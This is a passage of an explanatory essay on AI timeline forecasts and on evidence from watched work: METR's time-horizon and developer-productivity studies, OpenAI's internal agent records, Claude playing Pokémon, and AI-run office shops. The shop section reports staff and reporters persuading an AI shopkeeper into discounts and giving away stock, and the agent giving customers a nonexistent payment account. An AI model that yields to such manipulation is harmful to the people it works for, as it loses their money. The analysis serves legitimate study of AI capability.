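The forecast also fitted the past badly. When titotal extended its assumption about AI's effect on research speed back in time, it implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI was 3 to 30%. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug that explains at least part of the mismatch. They had meant only the part of the research speed above 1 to grow exponentially, but the code applied the growth to the entire value. When the model was run backwards, the speed therefore fell below 1, as though AI had once slowed research down. The bug had brought the median forecast forward by about nine months.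 The forecasters posted corrected graphs in *tdko's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, and these match the past much better.

Titotal found that the code for the second method never used the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but used saturation dates that the forecasters had entered themselves. The best-known graph of the forecast, which Kokotajlo and Alexander had shared and compared with new models, did not come from the simulation. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the simulation used 10%. A new model landing on that line therefore did not test the forecast.

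Finally, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data about equally well. One projected an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months. With only 11 data points, this objection is hard to answer. Epoch AI has since compared curves by how well they predict data left out of the fit, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. But Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, and that explanation is just as consistent with a one-time increase in pace as with doubling times that keep shrinking.

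Progress could also slow again. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of companies' computing budgets. METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no sign of a slowdown so far.

### The reply and the revisions

Lifland replied to titotal on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo, and offered a $500 bounty for the mistakes found. They conceded that the graph did not represent the simulation well, dropped the argument about release delays, and agreed that the RE-Bench step might be better left out. They denied that this overturned their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. At first they said the critique would not move their median significantly, but Lifland later edited the reply to say that it might.

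Their conclusion is still defensible because it is modest. Most of titotal's alternative curves, none of which titotal endorsed, reach a superhuman coder within ten years. The exact medians and ranges are much harder to defend. Zvi's *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. That objection is fair for a rough forecast, but it doesn't excuse a bug that shifted the forecast by nine months.

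Lifland had already revised the simulation in May 2025, moving the first method's median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the second's from December 2028 to March 2030. At the end of the year, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both methods. It put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old simulation had, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before then. In 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again.

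The milestone changed too, so the dates are easy to misread. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI so useful that a company would rather have no human researchers than keep the world's best and give up AI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
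|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | not given | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | about the end of 2028 | not given |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland's 2030 in the first row and mid-2030 in the third are forecasts for different milestones, and the Automated Coder is the easier one. The November date is for a harder milestone than either, so his timeline has shortened by more than the dates suggest.

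In their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. All these November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

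### Where judgment enters

Several inputs to trend forecasts are impressions of models, so the forecasts are less objective than they look. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for moving its forecast earlier that spring. Some came from METR's data, which led Kokotajlo to cut his estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his target horizon from three years to one after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, that second cut brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

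By August 2026 the AI Futures Project considered the target horizon too uncertain to rely on, and doubted that any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. It gave more weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The simplest version of this method assumes that the excess of uplift over one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the excess would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and an Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

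Nobody knows today's uplift very well. An Anthropic staff survey put it at 4, while Kokotajlo took 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound. With his other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives a forecast of autumn 2027, and 1.04 gives spring 2030. Much of the uplift estimate comes from people's sense of how much faster they work with AI, so hands-on experience now matters a great deal to a forecast that began with a benchmark.

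The forecasters also built a version based on AI companies' revenue, and were encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. But the same people chose the parameters for all three. They acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters. So the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be.

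The November revision drew on evidence from outside the simulation. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the simulation had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which moved the median for a Superhuman AI Researcher to February 2027. A simpler extrapolation gave July or September.

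### How the forecasts have fared

*AI 2027* made enough numerical predictions for its authors to compare actual progress with the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. By August the estimate was 70 to 90%. A critic quoted on the blog Second Thoughts noted that the February average included measures such as data centre construction, and that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The reply on the blog was that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but not that AI is speeding up research.

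Cotra's forecasts are simpler and easier to score. In January 2026, she wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that her predictions for 2025 had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark and badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. This is the opposite of the usual complaint that benchmark scores rise faster than AI's usefulness.

Cotra's guess for METR's longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. In March, she raised her guess to over 100 hours for the kind of software tasks METR was then using. By then, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved at least once 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and agents elsewhere had written a web browser and a C compiler.

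METR's November report gave horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, and the work week that The Information reported is about 40 hours. Both figures fit Cotra's January range and are far below her March guess. But METR had switched to harder tasks, as she had expected it would need to. A doubling time of 3.6 months, starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, would give nearly 70 hours by late November. Either Opus 4.6's true horizon was shorter than 12 hours, or an hour of work on the new tasks is harder for AI than an hour on the old ones. Until METR runs the same models on both sets of tasks, nobody can tell how far off the March guess was.

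## Evidence from watched and recorded work

Benchmark tasks are artificial, and sceptics can't check what happened in someone's private session with an agent. Some evidence avoids both problems, because nobody chose the task for being easy to score, and outsiders can watch the work or read records of it.

### Claude Plays Pokémon

In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic employee David Hershey began livestreaming the model's attempt to finish *Pokémon Red*, a 1990s children's game about exploring a map and training monsters to fight. Hershey tried each major new model on the game to find out what the model was like. He told Engadget, in *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first one where "you could squint and see signs of life."

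The harness gave Claude screenshots, navigation tools, files for notes and a second copy of Claude to criticise those notes. Claude wrote out its reasoning before each action, often in several paragraphs.

A LessWrong post from March 2025, *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, judged that Claude was playing worse than a six-year-old would. Claude's second attempt won two of the eight badges in 35,000 actions, or an estimated 140 hours. An average person finishes the whole game in about 26 hours. Claude spent 78 of its hours in Mt. Moon, a fairly simple cave, where it kept trying to talk to opponents it had already beaten and searched solid walls for exits. On the third attempt, it lost a battle and reappeared outside the cave. It mistook this for having made it through and deleted its notes on the route.

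The author blamed Claude's poor executive function, or ability to set goals, rank them and notice when a plan is failing. Claude already had notes, tools and unlimited time to think, so more of the same seemed unlikely to help. The author didn't think this ruled out AGI within two years, but felt it would take "some new paradigm".

One commenter objected that people get stuck in the same way. As a child, the commenter never got out of the game's first room, because to leave you have to stand on a carpet and press down. The commenter also suspected that Claude's executive function was fine and that its real handicaps were vision and memory.

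Later runs partly support the commenter's view. Claude Opus 4.5 took much better notes and got past the old obstacles, but then spent weeks in one office building because it kept dismissing the key card on the floor as irrelevant. Opus 4.6 reached the game's final cave and stayed there for months without working out which floor tiles were switches. Opus 4.7 recognised the switches and finished the game in May 2026. Viewers still disagreed about why Opus 4.6 had got stuck. One argued that it had seen the switches but made a reasoning mistake by dismissing them as decoration.

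So about fifteen months of ordinary model releases were enough for models to beat a game that had seemed to need a new paradigm. This counts against the 2025 post's inference, but the harness makes it hard to say how much. Hershey let Opus 4.7 save screenshots and enter longer sequences of button presses at once, but he had also removed some of the help that earlier models got. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the near-identical *Pokémon Blue* a year earlier, with a more helpful harness. *Research Notes*, a LessWrong post about running three companies' models on the game, found that results depend heavily on the harness. Nobody has run all the models from start to finish on the same one, which would be slow and expensive. Most comparisons therefore rest on a single run of one game for each model.

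That game is also among the best documented in the world. Anthropic reported that its later model Claude Fable 5 beat *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake, using only screenshots. A blogger, qingze, replicated the run, read the model's reasoning and found that it relied on facts that weren't on the screen. It wrote down the name of one item 141 turns before the game showed it. In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze attributes half of the model's fluency to memorised walkthroughs. Few jobs have a walkthrough to memorise, so the win is weaker evidence about unfamiliar work than it would seem from the game's length.

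### METR's trial with programmers

Anyone watching the stream can see Claude walk into a wall, but it is much harder, even for a programmer, to tell whether an AI tool is saving them time.

METR tested this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They brought 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, from large projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. Each task took around two hours. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour and recorded their screens.

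The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), as restated in a later update (METR, 2026).

The trial casts a lot of doubt on short timelines that rest on feeling more productive. That feeling depends on a guess about time saved, and these developers guessed wrongly even though they knew the code very well. The trial casts little doubt on the failures that Ruthenis and Patel reported, because someone who watches an agent repeat the same mistakes can see the failure without guessing.

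The result also conflicts with what benchmarks suggested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour and scored well on tests made from real software fixes, so a reader of those scores would have expected it to help at least somewhat with two-hour tasks. But on a benchmark, an agent works alone until a program accepts its output. These developers had to prompt the model, read its code and bring it up to their project's standards, and they threw away more than half of its suggestions.

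However, the result is narrow. It covers 16 people, most of them new to Cursor, who used models that are now nearly two years old to work on mature code they knew better than almost anyone else.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to update the first, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complained that people were already citing the 18% as a finding, although METR had said the data were too compromised for that.

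The study ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part withheld some tasks because they might be assigned to do them without AI, and one admitted to avoiding jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks on which AI was banned. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged participation. Some developers did other work while their agents ran, so the hours they logged for a task were no longer a reliable measure of how long it took. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw figures, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much larger.

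The developers' refusals don't prove a big speed-up, even though refusing meant turning down money. Developers in the first trial liked AI while it slowed them down, and people may prefer it because the work is less tiring.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the same data, found a 6% speed-up overall and a 12% speed-up on tasks where the developers had predicted large time savings. If that difference is real, programmers have some idea of where AI helps, even if they badly misjudge how much.

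METR is now wary of such impressions. In May 2026, METR (2026) argued that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence about risk, partly because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers. Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions, but it has its own problems. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. The calculation holds only if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful when code takes almost no effort to write. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

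### Records from inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often agents finish the work that OpenAI's researchers give them, which is closer to what a forecaster wants to know. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

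Placing each band at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and fitting METR's curve to these two success rates gives a rough 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. That is a doubling time of five months, between METR's original estimate of seven months and its latest of 3.6. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This estimate is much less reliable because it lies well outside both bands, but the agents seem to have improved far more at long tasks than at completing short ones dependably.

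OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise doesn't measure the models' improvement alone. Researchers may give agents harder problems as their trust grows, which would hide progress, or they may have learned which tasks suit an agent, which would exaggerate it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) had announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. The figures also put that announcement in perspective, since an agent can complete some tasks of that length and still fail most tasks that take an afternoon.

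Anthropic has released less data, but it let METR study the company from inside. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked there for eleven weeks from August 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. This work produced the estimate of doubled progress that moved the AI Futures Project's forecast in November. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

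The main measurement behind that estimate is again a benchmark trend. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other companies' models, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The estimate is about well-specified tasks, so it leaves out most of Patel's concerns.

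METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is even harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible readings. For outsiders, this part of the assessment is like an unusually well-informed friend's impression of a model, which they may trust but can't check by going over the reasoning.

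The redactions matter because Anthropic's public wording was already more confident than its private wording. In August the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called a factor above 2 plausible in the private version, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

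### Naam's comparison

Three days after OpenAI published its figures, the technology writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared them with the forecasts. One extrapolation, which converts scores on the Epoch AI index into METR-style time horizons, implies that on 1 September the best model could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam puts that at 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's records (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one in Google's (about 9 minutes). The pace in *AI 2027* also gives a horizon more than 100 times as long as those in the records. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either projection.

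Part of the gap comes from the choice of measures. METR's November report found a horizon of about 27 hours at 50% reliability. METR never measured 26.7 hours at 80%, and an 80% horizon is usually several times shorter. The ratio of 133 also compares the best model from any company with OpenAI's internal work. When Naam uses the same models on both sides, the ratio drops to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. OpenAI's models still do worse in OpenAI's offices than the index predicts, and another reply, that Anthropic may be far ahead, can't explain that.

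Critics also raised the problem of impossible tasks. METR tries to make sure that its tasks can be solved, but researchers at a company will sometimes ask for things that can't be done or that need a permission the agent lacks. Suppose 15% of their requests are like this (an invented figure). An agent would then need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With the β of 0.6 from the earlier example, this makes the 80% horizon five times shorter, but the 50% horizon only 1.5 times shorter. Impossible tasks therefore distort the 80% horizon, which Naam chose, more than the 50% horizon. They would also explain why the 80% horizon in OpenAI's records hardly changes, since better models still can't fulfill impossible requests.

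A second factor of five or more could arise because METR's contractors work more slowly than people who already know the code. If OpenAI's time estimates reflect how fast its own researchers work, its agents will seem to have much shorter horizons. Two factors of five multiply to 25, fairly close to 33. This is only a sketch, but it suggests that Naam's records and METR's benchmark could both be roughly right.

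An impossible request shouldn't count against an AI, but unfamiliarity with the code is a real obstacle to replacing a researcher. Even if the whole 33-fold gap is real, it amounts to about five doublings, which would delay a forecast by 18 months at METR's latest pace or three years at its original one. Naam's case for much longer timelines depends on the gap continuing to widen, and OpenAI's records support that widening much better at 80% reliability than at 50%.

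### AI-run shops

At OpenAI, people choose which research tasks to give an agent. Running a shop is messier because the agent has to decide for itself what needs doing, and customers may try to cheat it.

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices, emailed suppliers and chatted with customers, while people did the physical work. It easily found suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost and told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. Staff repeatedly talked it into giving discounts. When one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the 25% employee discount, Claude announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within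 days. A more capable model might have avoided any one of these mistakes, but the return to discounting looks more like the problem Patel described, of an employee who doesn't learn from the previous week's work.

By the end of 2025, newer Claude models running the shop in Anthropic's offices, with better tools for tracking costs and customers, had largely stopped losing money. Anthropic gave much of the credit to procedures such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. As with Pokémon, the model and the harness improved together, so we can't tell from the shop's accounts how much each contributed. A version in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom did far worse, losing more than $1,000 after reporters persuaded it to give away its stock, including a PlayStation.
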